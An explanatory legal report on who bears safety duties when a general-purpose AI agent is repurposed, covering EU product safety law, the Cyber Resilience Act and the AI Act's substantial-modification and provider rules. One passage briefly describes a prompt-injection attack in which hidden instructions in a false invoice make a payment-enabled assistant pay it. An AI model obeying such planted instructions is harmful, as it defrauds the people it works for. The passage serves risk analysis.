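# Who is responsible for safety when a general-purpose AI agent is repurposed: EU product safety law and its limits

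## What is a repurposed agent, and which EU safety rules cover it?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions, such as sending email or running code, through tools. Repurposing an agent means using it for a purpose its supplier did not intend, with or without a technical change. The European Union has no separate law on agents. They are covered by its product safety law, which requires companies to check that their products are safe before selling them, and by the AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024 that applies the same method to AI.

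Product safety law developed around goods with a fairly fixed use. A drill maker knows how people use drills, and tests the drill and writes the manual for those uses. A general-purpose agent can answer customers at one company and check invoices at another, and a company can often change the agent's use by typing a few sentences. The supplier may never hear of the new use, and the company may not know which tests the supplier ran.

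### The parts of an agent and who controls them

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, distinguish agents from other AI by how they work. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, uses outside software to do them, works through the intermediate steps without asking for approval at each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results. They treat the use of outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

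The model does the planning. The company that trains it, the model developer, usually also runs it on its own servers, so companies further down the chain cannot inspect it closely or change it much. They can do both if the developer publishes the model's weights. The agent supplier turns the model into an agent and sells it under its own name. The supplier writes standing instructions for the model in ordinary language, and the customer adds its own.

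Tools are the agent's connections to other software, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a payment system. The supplier decides which connections are possible, and the customer decides which to switch on. Memory is the store of files, notes and past conversations that the agent can consult later. The supplier designs the store, but the customer's work fills it, so two copies of the same agent can behave differently after a few months. Permissions limit what the agent may do with its tools. For instance, it may be allowed to read mail but not delete it, or to send a message only after a person approves. The supplier sets the range of possible permissions, and the customer chooses within it.

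A deploying business, meaning an organisation that uses the agent in its work, has little control over the model but a great deal of control over everything that determines the agent's purpose.

This invented case involves four companies. A model developer trains a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks and be used in many different systems, and sells access to it. An agent supplier builds an office assistant on that model. Its sales pages and instructions describe help with mail, calendars and documents, and do not mention recruitment. An online marketplace lists the assistant, and a retailer buys it there for its head office. Some months later, the retailer's personnel department connects the assistant to the mailbox that receives job applications, writes a page of instructions on what makes a good shop worker, and has it rank the applicants. Managers interview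 from the top of the list. Nobody has retrained the model or changed the code, and none of the four companies has assessed the assistant for use in hiring.

The change of use matters because the AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, from banned practices down to uses it leaves almost alone. An assistant that drafts mail sits near the bottom. Ranking applicants belongs to the high-risk group, which carries the strictest requirements short of a ban. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of this group, and Nannini and colleagues put recruitment agents in it too. They argue that an agent's legal treatment depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects, since most agents are similar internally. Having managers make the final choice does not help the retailer. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the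 Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose or field of use.

### How product safety law assigns duties

EU product safety law assigns duties by role. Under *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the General Product Safety Regulation, a manufacturer is whoever makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under its own name. An importer brings a product in from outside the EU, a distributor passes it on, and online marketplaces have a separate role. One company can hold several roles, depending on what it does with each product. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) give the example of a reseller that is a distributor for the goods it buys in and a manufacturer for the goods it rebrands.

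The AI Act calls its counterpart to the manufacturer the provider. An annotated copy of the Act's *Article 25* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and brings it out under its own name. The Act calls the user a deployer, and the definition reproduced in *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* excludes anyone who uses the system for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the model developer is the provider of a model, the agent supplier is the provider of a system, and the retailer starts out as a deployer. The retailer may not remain a deployer, because EU law can pass the maker's duties to a company that substantially modifies a product or gives it a new purpose.

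The maker's duties begin when it places the product on the market, which means first supplying it in the EU in the course of business, for money or free of charge. That moment is harder to identify for software that changes every few weeks than for a drill, and the Commission applies the test differently under different laws. Its general product safety guidelines apply the test to each individual unit. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products, the Commission applies it to versions. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of Commission guidance from July 2026, a maker places software on the market when it first supplies the finished version. Later downloads of that version do not count as placing it on the market again, and an update counts as a new product only if it is a substantial modification.

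Before placing a product on the market, the manufacturer must analyse its risks and write technical documentation, which it must keep available to the authorities for ten years. The General Product Safety Regulation requires the product to be safe under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. Some of the factors manufacturers must consider are well suited to agents, including any "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" and the effect of other products that people will foreseeably connect, even separate items that change how the product works.

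The AI Act relies more heavily on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider has in mind, as shown in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. That purpose largely determines whether the system is high-risk. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses would count as part of its intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the rest of the material suggests they are allowed. The office assistant's pages describe three kinds of office work and neither offer nor exclude hiring, so it is arguable whether hiring is part of its intended purpose.

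All of these are safety duties, which a company owes before anyone is harmed. National market surveillance authorities enforce them and can act against a company that skipped its risk analysis, even if its product never hurt anybody. Liability applies when an injured person seeks compensation after harm, and it follows separate rules, including the Product Liability Directive.

### Which laws can reach an agent

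In the European Commission's view, the AI Act covers agents without needing a separate category for them. Its help-desk answer, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, notes that the term has no legal definition and that people use it for different things. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose AI model and, because it usually has some form of interface, will count as an AI system, so the rules for models and for systems both apply. Nannini and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the Act's definition of an AI system, which already mentions varying levels of autonomy and influence on physical or virtual environments. They add that when a company builds an agent on another company's model, the law regulates the model and the agent separately, often with a different company responsible for each.

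The argument that the Act covers agents is convincing, but it is much less clear how its duties apply to a system that chooses its own steps. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues found no guidance from the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, on autonomous tool use or on behaviour that changes while an agent runs.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, added the Act's first mention of agentic AI. It appears in a list of codes describing which technologies an independent testing body is competent to assess. One code covers emerging technologies that no other code covers, "including Agentic AI". Another covers systems based on general-purpose models, which include most agents. The list does not define agentic AI or affect who owes which duty.

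Several other laws can apply alongside the AI Act, depending on what the agent does and how the supplier delivers it.

| Law | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | AI systems, according to the risk of their use; general-purpose AI models, under separate rules | Bans from 2 February 2025; model rules from 2 August 2025; most other rules from 2 August 2026; high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses) and 2 August 2028 (AI in Annex I products) |
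| General Product Safety Regulation | Health and safety risks of consumer products, where no more specific EU law covers them | 13 December 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Cybersecurity of hardware and software that connects to a device or network | Reporting duties from 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive (2024 version) | Compensation for harm from defective products, including software | Products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 |
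| Medical Device Regulation | Devices, including software, that the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose | 26 May 2021 |
| Machinery Regulation | Machinery and its safety components, including software | 20 January 2027; added requirements for high-risk AI by 2 August 2028 |

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking. Annex I lists product laws, and AI is high-risk under that route when it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo third-party assessment. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 for Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I, because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised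 standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

The delay also covers Article 25, under which a company that changes a system's purpose can become its provider. So in December 2026 the retailer can rank applicants without having to meet any of the Act's high-risk duties. It must still follow other rules. Nannini and colleagues point to the data protection rules on automated decisions, and the AI Act's bans already apply, as do its transparency rules for systems that interact with people or generate content.

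High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are also exempt until their design changes significantly. One lawfully marketed unit is enough to extend the exemption to later units of the same type and model. A supplier that keeps rebuilding its agent will probably lose the exemption soon. A retailer that repurposed its assistant before December 2027 through instructions alone could argue that the design has not changed since then, but it is unsettled whether new instructions count as a design change.

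The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties start this September, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Whether the Act covers an agent depends on how the software reaches the user. According to Orrick's explanation of the July guidance, the Act covers software that users download, install or otherwise receive to run on their own systems, but usually not software that runs remotely. If the retailer's staff install the office assistant as a program, the Act applies to it and to any remote processing that the program needs to work and that the supplier designed or took responsibility for. If they open the same assistant in a browser, the Act normally does not apply. A model that another company developed and hosts does not fit the definition of remote processing well, even when the agent cannot work without it.

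An agent repurposed for medical use or for machinery may fall under the laws covering those products. If a clinic sets up an office assistant to sort patients by urgency, medical device law may apply, and from August 2028 the AI Act's high-risk rules may apply as well. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 removed machinery from the products to which those high-risk rules apply directly, and instead requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. It also narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI that only assists users or improves efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people or property. An agent that schedules warehouse robots might or might not count as a safety component under this definition.

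### Is software sold on its own a product?

The General Product Safety Regulation applies where the other laws leave gaps, so it matters whether it covers an agent that comes with no physical device. The regulation defines a product as "any item" meant for consumers or likely to be used by them, and the definition does not mention software. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the earlier consensus was that the regulation covered physical goods and that software mattered only as a component affecting their safety.

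The Commission rejected that reading in questions and answers published on 27 November 2024. The current version, the European Commission's *EU General Product Safety Regulation*, treats standalone software as a product, though the regulation governs only its safety. The guidelines of November 2025 go further by naming apps and chatbots, and they place the safety risks of low-risk AI products under the regulation. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, considers the inclusion of pure software questionable given how the legislation came about.

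The text offers some support for either view of whether software is a product. "Any item" is broad, and the definition includes things supplied free of charge or as part of a service. The reference to learning functions also suggests that the drafters had software in mind, although a connected toy can learn too. However, the same article uses the word "software" when it defines an online interface, so the word's absence from the definition of a product is at least noticeable, and the Cyber Resilience Act explicitly names software products. The wording better supports the Commission's view, and a supplier would be rash to plan on the opposite one. But neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

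The EU's general product safety regulation does not cover services, but the Commission lists chatbots as products even though most run on their makers' servers. On that view, an agent used in a browser can be a product under the regulation and still fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

For the office assistant, the regulation's other limits matter more than the dispute over software. The regulation does not apply to products that are intended exclusively for professional use and that consumers are not reasonably likely to use. A supplier that sells only to companies, under business contracts, may therefore fall outside it, though this is harder to argue if the supplier lists its assistant on a marketplace open to everybody. The regulation is also limited to protecting health and safety. This includes mental health, so it covers an agent that causes a private user anxiety or sleeplessness.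 If the retailer's assistant puts a qualified applicant at the bottom of the list for a bad reason, that is a different kind of harm, which the AI Act's high-risk rules will address from December 2027.

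## When does changing a product make someone its manufacturer?

A company that alters a finished product and resells it may be selling something the original manufacturer never assessed, so EU law treats that company as a manufacturer too. For consumer products, the rule is in Article 13 of the EU's General Product Safety Regulation. It applies to anyone who places a product on the market under their own name or trademark and anyone who "substantially modifies" one.

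The modifier takes on the manufacturer's duties in Article 9. It must analyse and document the product's risks, put its name and contact details on the product, investigate complaints, and withdraw or recall the product if it proves dangerous. The European Commission's guidelines of November 2025 describe the modified product as a new product from a different manufacturer.

### What counts as a substantial modification

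Article 13 covers changes "by physical or digital means", so a software change can qualify, just as a new part can. A change is substantial only if it affects the product's safety, was not foreseen in the initial risk assessment, creates a new or greater hazard, and was not made by a consumer for their own use.

The regulation protects only health and safety, so a change that makes an agent slower or lets it leak a customer list meets the safety condition only if someone could be hurt as a result. A change that lets a companion chatbot advise users on medicine doses probably meets the condition.

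Whether a change was foreseen depends on the risk analysis that the manufacturer wrote before the product went on sale. A manufacturer that anticipated a change and dealt with its risks remains responsible for the product after somebody makes that change. If the analysis covers few changes, more of the later ones can count as substantial, and more responsibility moves to the people who make them. Article 9 does not oblige the manufacturer to show its risk analysis to a company that wants to alter the product, so that company may have to guess whether the manufacturer foresaw its change.

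The hazard condition is easy to meet. A change need only alter the nature of the hazard, create a new hazard, or raise the level of risk. The regulation defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and Article 13 sets no minimum increase. On this wording, a change that removes one danger and creates another still meets the condition.

The consumer exception covers changes that consumers make themselves, or have others make on their behalf, for their own use. A parent who raises the legs of a child's bed does not become a bed manufacturer, and neither does the carpenter the parent hires. The exception does not cover a carpenter who alters ten beds and sells them. Like the parent, a private user who connects an assistant to their own blood sugar readings is covered.

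A business is never a consumer, so it cannot use this exception even when it alters a product only for its own staff. This may make little practical difference, because the main duties in Article 9 apply when a manufacturer places a product on the market, and a business that keeps the altered product in-house does not supply it to anyone. It could therefore count as a manufacturer without having those duties.

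None of the four conditions refers to the product's purpose, so Article 13 does not apply to a new use that leaves the product unchanged. Standing on a chair to change a light bulb, for example, does not modify the chair. For an agent, it is hard to tell whether a page of new instructions changes the product or is just a way of using it. "Digital means" is broad enough to include instructions that the agent stores and follows every time it runs, but the regulation does not settle the point.

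### Responsibility for the part or for the whole

Under Article 13, anyone who substantially modifies a product takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part the change affects, or for the entire product if the modification "has an impact on its safety". Read literally, this always makes the modifier responsible for the entire product, because a change must affect the product's safety to count as substantial.

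The European Commission's guidelines avoid that result by limiting the modifier's duties to the modified part, provided that the change does not affect the product as a whole. This reading of Article 13 is the sensible one, since otherwise the words about the affected part would serve no purpose. Article 22 of the Cyber Resilience Act (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) is better drafted, because it makes the modifier responsible for the entire product if the change affects the cybersecurity of the product "as a whole".

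Under the guidelines, the modifier must show that the rest of the product is unaffected, but it does not have to repeat tests or write new documents for aspects that its change does not affect. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the original manufacturer remains responsible for the unmodified part under the Commission's final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act when a change does not affect the whole product's cybersecurity.

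This division suits products whose parts do separate jobs. A new handle on a saucepan affects the handle and perhaps its fixings. An agent has one model that reads everything and decides which tool to use, so a new payment tool changes what can happen after any email the agent reads. A modifier who added that tool would find it hard to show that the change affected nothing else.

### Maintenance, modification and the Blue Guide

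Article 13 resembles an older test in the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), a non-binding manual on the EU laws that set common requirements for particular kinds of product. The European Commission quotes the test in its draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act from March 2026. A product that has undergone important changes counts as new if:

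- the change modifies its original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this;
- the change alters the kind of hazard, or increases a risk, that the relevant law covers; and
- someone makes the product available, or puts it into service where the relevant law covers that step.

Putting a product into service means using it for the first time for its intended purpose. If a law covers this step, a business can become a manufacturer by altering a product and using it itself. Under a law that covers only making products available, the business can become a manufacturer only if it supplies the altered product to someone else.

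Under the Blue Guide, a software update also makes a product new if it changes the original intended functions, type or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee, it changes the hazard or raises the risk, and someone then makes the product available or puts it into service. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, says that software updates and repairs may count as maintenance as long as they do not affect compliance with the applicable requirements.

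Maintenance keeps a product within what its manufacturer assessed, even when it improves the product. The Commission's draft guidance gives the example of a manufacturer that replaces a server's faulty memory with a faster part. The server is still the same product because its new performance stays within the assessed use. But if the repair, whatever its size, changes how the server carries out its core functions in a way the risk assessment had not considered, the manufacturer has substantially modified the server.

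### How the rule differs between laws

Several EU laws contain their own version of the rule, and they differ most on whether a new purpose is enough by itself.

| Law | What change counts | Is a new purpose enough by itself? | What the modifier answers for | Changes for one's own use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | An unforeseen change that affects safety and brings a new, different or greater hazard | No | The affected part, or the whole product if the change affects all of it | Consumers are exempt |
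| Machinery Regulation | An unforeseen change that creates a hazard or raises a risk, and calls for certain new protective measures | No | The machine; in an assembly of machines, only the affected one if the rest stays safe | Non-professional users are exempt |
| Medical Device Regulation, Article 16 | A new intended purpose, or a change that may affect compliance | Yes | The device | No general exemption, but one for adapting a device to an individual patient without changing its purpose |
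| Cyber Resilience Act | A change that affects compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements, or alters the purpose the manufacturer assessed | No, the product itself must change | The affected part, or the whole product if the change affects its cybersecurity as a whole | Outside the rule unless the modifier makes the product available |

The Machinery Regulation has the narrowest test. A change that creates a new hazard counts only if it also requires new guards or protective devices that mean altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. These criteria suit a press or a crane better than a robot that behaves differently because of new software, where the remedy is more software. The regulation exempts non-professional users who modify machinery for their own use. Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*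 calls this exemption strange, but it is consistent with the consumer exception in Article 13, and without it a hobbyist who modified a lathe at home would have to complete a manufacturer's paperwork.

Medical device law, by contrast, goes furthest in covering changes of purpose. Under Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation, an importer, distributor or anyone else who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations, even if the device is unchanged. Suppose a distributor buys fingertip oxygen meters that the manufacturer intended for occasional checks on adults, and advertises them for monitoring babies overnight. Although the distributor has not altered the meters, it now needs evidence that they are safe and work for babies.

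That regulation defines a device's intended purpose by its label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation, so advertising a device for a new use fairly clearly changes its purpose. It is less clear whether a hospital changes the purpose if it only uses the device differently on its own wards. Article 16 also applies only to products that are already medical devices. An office assistant is not one, so a clinic that turns it into a tool for sorting patients has to look first at how the law defines a device and a manufacturer.

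The Cyber Resilience Act falls between these positions. A new purpose can make someone a manufacturer, but only when it results from a change to the product. Whoever changes the product must also make the changed version available on the market, so a business that reworks an installed agent for its own office does not become its manufacturer under Article 22.

### Software updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

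The Commission's guidance on this law is the most detailed official treatment of software changes. Orrick reports that, under the final guidance of July 2026, an update is substantial if it changes the product's intended purpose, significantly alters its cybersecurity risk profile or affects its compliance with the essential requirements. The Commission's March draft lists what to check: new routes for an attack, new kinds of attack, and changes in how likely or damaging a known attack would be.

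Several examples in the draft are close to what agent suppliers do. In one, a dashboard that displays data from factory machines can now also adjust and restart them. In another, an app that sorts and searches a person's emails and documents starts building profiles of its user and deciding by itself what to promote or suppress. The Commission treats both products as substantially modified because each has gone from showing information to acting on it, which the original assessment did not cover.

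Adding a small feature can also be a substantial modification. In the draft, a "remember me" option that stores login tokens on the user's device counts as one if nobody assessed the risk of token theft. The final guidance appears to keep this approach, because SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a security consultancy's summary, uses persistent login as an example of a small change that can matter.

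A manufacturer can avoid this result by covering later changes in the original assessment. The draft describes a monitoring system sold with its automatic controls switched off. Switching them on later is not a substantial modification because the original assessment covers it, including a way for the operator to override the controls and a safe state for failures. Security updates are usually not substantial modifications either, but an update that fixes a flaw by moving encryption from the user's computer to the manufacturer's server is one, because it gives the product a new purpose and new risks.

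The final guidance also distinguishes modifying a product from building one out of components. Addleshaw Goddard explains that a company which assembles components into a new product and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer of the whole, even if it bought or adapted every component. An agent supplier that builds on another company's model and sells an installable program is therefore the manufacturer of the whole program, and its duties extend beyond the code it wrote around the model.

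Under the Commission's draft guidance, a company that substantially modifies its own product remains the manufacturer, but the modified version counts as newly placed on the market. VDW (2026), the German machine tool builders' association, disputes this. It argues that lawmakers deliberately left the original manufacturer out of Article 22 because it already has to keep the product secure throughout the support period. VDW is right that Article 22 concerns other people, but that does not settle whether the manufacturer's own new version needs a fresh conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements. The Commission's view fits the definition better, because the first assessment never examined a version with the new purpose, whoever made it.

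### Why the maker's stated purpose matters

Anyone applying these tests first has to know which law covers the product. Two judgments of the Court of Justice show that this can depend heavily on the manufacturer's stated purpose. Both concern the older Medical Devices Directive, but the current regulation also defines a device by its manufacturer's intended purpose.

*Brain Products* (C-219/11), from 2012, concerned ActiveTwo, a system that recorded electrical activity in the human brain. Its manufacturer, BioSemi, did not sell it for medical use. Brain Products wanted a German court to stop the sales because the system was not certified as a medical device, and argued that equipment for investigating a process in the human body was a medical device whatever its maker intended. The Court of Justice held that such equipment is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical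 purpose. It gave the example of sports equipment that measures how organs are working but has no medical use, and saw no justification for requiring its manufacturers to obtain medical certification.

*Snitem* (C-329/16, 2017) shows that a manufacturer's choice of functions also affects whether its product is a medical device. Philips sold hospital software that helped doctors prescribe drugs. A French decree required national certification of such software. Philips and the trade association Snitem challenged the decree, arguing that software already certified as a medical device under EU law should not need a second approval. The Court held that a function which uses an individual patient's data to detect unsuitable drugs, dangerous combinations and excessive doses makes software a medical device for that function, even if the software never acts on the body, but that software which only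 stores or transmits patient records is not a medical device. If a program contains modules of both kinds, only the medical modules have to meet the device rules.

Under these judgments, a manufacturer chooses its product's purpose, but the product must be consistent with that choice. Where the product is used does not decide its purpose. A spreadsheet does not become a medical device because a nurse opens it, but a supplier that builds in a dose checker for individual patients will struggle to say it had no medical purpose. This approach makes sense because a manufacturer can prepare evidence for the uses it intends, but not for every use a customer might think of.

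The approach is less helpful for general-purpose agents, because their suppliers build very few specific functions into them. An office assistant can compare a patient's prescriptions if someone uploads them and asks, although no one designed a module for it. The supplier can truthfully describe the assistant's purpose as office work, so the medical purpose exists only in the clinic's instructions, which the supplier may never see.

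### A bed and an office assistant

A furniture shop that buys low wooden bed frames, fits long legs and a ladder, and sells them as loft beds becomes a manufacturer under Article 13 of the General Product Safety Regulation, which applies fully to furniture. The change meets all the conditions in Article 13. It affects safety because people can now fall from the bed, and falling from a height is a new hazard. The original manufacturer's risk analysis did not foresee the change because it assessed a bed that stands 30 centimetres off the floor. The shop is also altering the beds to sell them.

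The Blue Guide's test would give the same answer, although its main subject is products that have their own EU requirements. People still sleep in the bed, but its type and performance have changed, the danger is different, and the shop makes it available. The long legs put new strain on every joint, so the shop is responsible for the whole bed. It can still rely on the original manufacturer's tests of the varnish. Replacing a cracked slat with a similar one would have been maintenance.

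For software, suppose a reseller takes the installed version of the office assistant, which the supplier designed and assessed for drafting replies that a person checks and sends. The reseller connects it to online banking, lets it pay invoices without approval, and sells this version to small firms and private customers.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, this is almost certainly a substantial modification. The assistant could previously only draft text and can now make payments, a change similar to giving the dashboard control of the factory machines. An attacker can send a false invoice with hidden instructions and get the assistant to pay it, which was impossible before. Because any incoming message might now cause a payment, the change affects the security of the whole product. The reseller makes the modified assistant available to others, so it will have to meet the Act's main duties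 as the manufacturer once they begin in December 2027.

The Blue Guide's software test supports the same conclusion when applied to cybersecurity, because the update adds an unforeseen function, raises the risk, and reaches customers. But the change probably does not make the reseller a manufacturer under the General Product Safety Regulation, even for the private customers. Losing money is not an injury, so the change fails the condition on safety unless it also threatens somebody's health. The Medical Device Regulation and the Machinery Regulation do not apply.

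The retailer that uses its assistant to rank job applicants does not become a manufacturer under any of these four laws. It does not sell the assistant, rejected applicants suffer no physical injury, and hiring is neither a medical purpose nor a machine function. The AI Act therefore needs its own version of the rule to cover the retailer. CERRE observes that the AI Act's definition of substantial modification has the same structure as the one in the Cyber Resilience Act.

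### When the product changes every week

All these tests compare a product with an earlier description of it. They work only if somebody recorded a first assessment or stated a purpose, and somebody later made a distinct change that an authority could date. The bed met both conditions, but an agent can go a month without meeting either.

Suppose the supplier of the office assistant adds a tool for reading spreadsheets in the first week of March. In the second week, the retailer connects a shared mailbox. By the third, the assistant has stored several hundred notes on how staff like things done and has begun to follow them. In the fourth, the model developer replaces the model on its servers with a newer one that plans further ahead. At the end of the month, the assistant reads complaints, looks up each customer's spending and answers the big spenders first. No single change caused this behaviour,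 and the supplier, the retailer and the model developer all contributed to it.

To apply the tests, an authority needs an assessment to compare the assistant with. CERRE argues that general-purpose systems usually lack one under the AI Act, because nobody has carried out a conformity assessment that fixes their purpose. A supplier may have written a risk analysis under another law, but if it describes the purpose only as "helps with office work", the authority has little basis for deciding which changes the supplier foresaw.

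It is also unclear which version a change should be compared with. Article 13 refers to the initial risk assessment. If an agent changes every week, almost everything about it will be unforeseen in that assessment after a year, so small changes could make one company after another a manufacturer. The Cyber Resilience Act, however, requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments up to date. If the supplier compares each release with last week's assessment, every change looks minor, and the agent can become a different product without any single change being large enough to make someone its manufacturer. Comparing each release with the last full assessment would catch gradual change, but the supplier would need to repeat that assessment often enough for the comparison to be useful.

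Memory is a harder case still because it changes through ordinary use. Article 13 applies to a person who modifies a product, but when an assistant picks up a habit from a few hundred conversations, it is difficult to say who modified it or when. The retailer's staff were only doing their jobs, and all the supplier did that month was leave the memory switched on.

A model is replaced on a specific date, but the supplier and the retailer may learn of it late. CERRE considers a similar case, in which the vendor of a hiring system swaps the underlying model and the system's accuracy changes significantly. Whether the swap is substantial depends largely on whether the first assessment anticipated it. CERRE also describes a hospital where one system's risk scores feed into other vendors' systems. A routine update to the scoring system can make a ward alarm less reliable even though nobody has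 changed the alarm itself. An agent connected to a dozen outside services can be affected in the same way by an update to any of them.

Suppliers can reduce these problems by assessing planned changes in advance, as the manufacturer of the monitoring system did in the Commission's draft. The manufacturer could do this because it knew which controls it would switch on and had built the safeguards for them. An agent supplier can do the same for a list of named tools, with fixed limits on what the agent may do with each. It cannot do so for "any software the customer connects", because no one can test for or guard against hazards that have not been identified.

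## When does repurposing an agent make a company its provider under the AI Act?

Although the other product laws do not make the retailer a manufacturer, the AI Act can make it the provider of its office assistant. Article 25 gives the provider's duties to any distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that does one of the following:

- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk AI system that is already on the market or in service;
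- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk afterwards; or
- changes the intended purpose of an AI system that nobody has classified as high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

Rebranding is the simplest case, because the system itself need not change. In that case, the companies can allocate the duties differently by contract. Article 25 mentions no such option for a modification or a change of purpose, so a clause in the supplier's terms probably cannot stop the retailer from becoming the provider.

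The retailer can also become a provider without selling anything. Article 25 covers deployers, and CERRE notes that putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use.

When a company becomes the provider of an agent it has repurposed, the original supplier stops being the provider of "that specific AI system". The supplier remains the provider of the assistant it sells to everyone else, and it may have to give the new provider information and technical access.

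### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made to an AI system after it reaches the market or enters service, which the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or change the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment.

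Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and recorded them in the technical documentation. Changes arising from an agent's memory could qualify if the supplier had tested what the agent may remember and set limits on it. A supplier that simply leaves the memory switched on has not determined any changes in advance.

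As under the other product laws, much depends on what the first assessment covers. CERRE calls this scope a strategic choice for providers because it determines how companies along the chain share the work of reassessment.

To show how hard the definition is to apply, CERRE describes a high-risk system that a vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The company that bought it then makes various changes.

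| Change | What shifts | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| The company also uses it to choose staff for promotion, adds attendance and performance records, and has it analyse video recordings | The purpose, the data and the functions | Probably, unless the first assessment covered these changes |
| The company uses it for every job it advertises | The range of people affected | Unclear, because the use is still recruitment |
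| The company retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | Possibly its accuracy for different demographic groups | Probably not, if the provider planned the retraining and the results stay within the assessed limits |
| The company changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings | Who gets an interview, although the code is the same | Unclear, though a vendor that offers a setting can reasonably be expected to have assessed it |

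CERRE wants official guidance to sort changes by whether they occur in the model, the system around it, the safeguards or the human oversight arrangements. The system around the model includes tools, data sources and standing instructions, which are the parts of an agent that deploying businesses change most easily. CERRE also suggests listing changes that do and do not qualify, with numerical thresholds where feasible.

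Suppliers often test a new version by sending it to a random share of their users. The Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE points out that such a trial could count as research or as the release of a modified system, which might first require a new conformity assessment. High-risk systems have a separate, supervised route for real-world testing, which requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

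### What the new provider has to do

A company that becomes the provider of a high-risk system has to:

- manage the system's risks throughout its life, and control the quality of the data used to develop and test it;
- write technical documentation, and give users the information they need to operate the system properly;
- make human oversight possible, and ensure suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
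- run a quality management system;
- complete a conformity assessment and register the system in an EU database; and
- monitor the system in use and report serious incidents to the authorities.

For a hiring system, the company carries out the conformity assessment itself. According to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that may need an outside testing body. The regulation also lets smaller companies use a simplified documentation form and simplify parts of their quality management.

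The list is still demanding for a retailer whose only contribution was a page of instructions. The retailer cannot inspect the model or the data behind it, so it depends on the supplier and the model developer for much of the evidence. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), an article by compliance practitioners, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue.

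### Does the retailer become the provider?

The change-of-purpose rule applies to the retailer if the assistant was not already high-risk, the retailer changed the assistant's intended purpose, and ranking applicants is a high-risk use.

Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, and the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 expressly cover tools that produce lists such as "top 5 candidates". Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems on the Annex III list, but only those that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things like their likely performance at work. According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*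 (2026), a law firm's summary, recruitment systems usually profile people in some way. The retailer's assistant profiles applicants when it judges who would make a good shop worker.

It is harder to show that the retailer changed the intended purpose, because the provider's own materials define that purpose and the retailer cannot rewrite them. Read strictly, this would mean that no deployer could ever change a system's purpose, which cannot be right because Article 25 expressly includes deployers. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) argues instead that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose. That is too broad as a general statement, since the definition names the provider, but it leads to the sensible result under Article 25. The retailer's instructions give its own copy of the assistant a new purpose, so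 the retailer becomes the provider of that copy.

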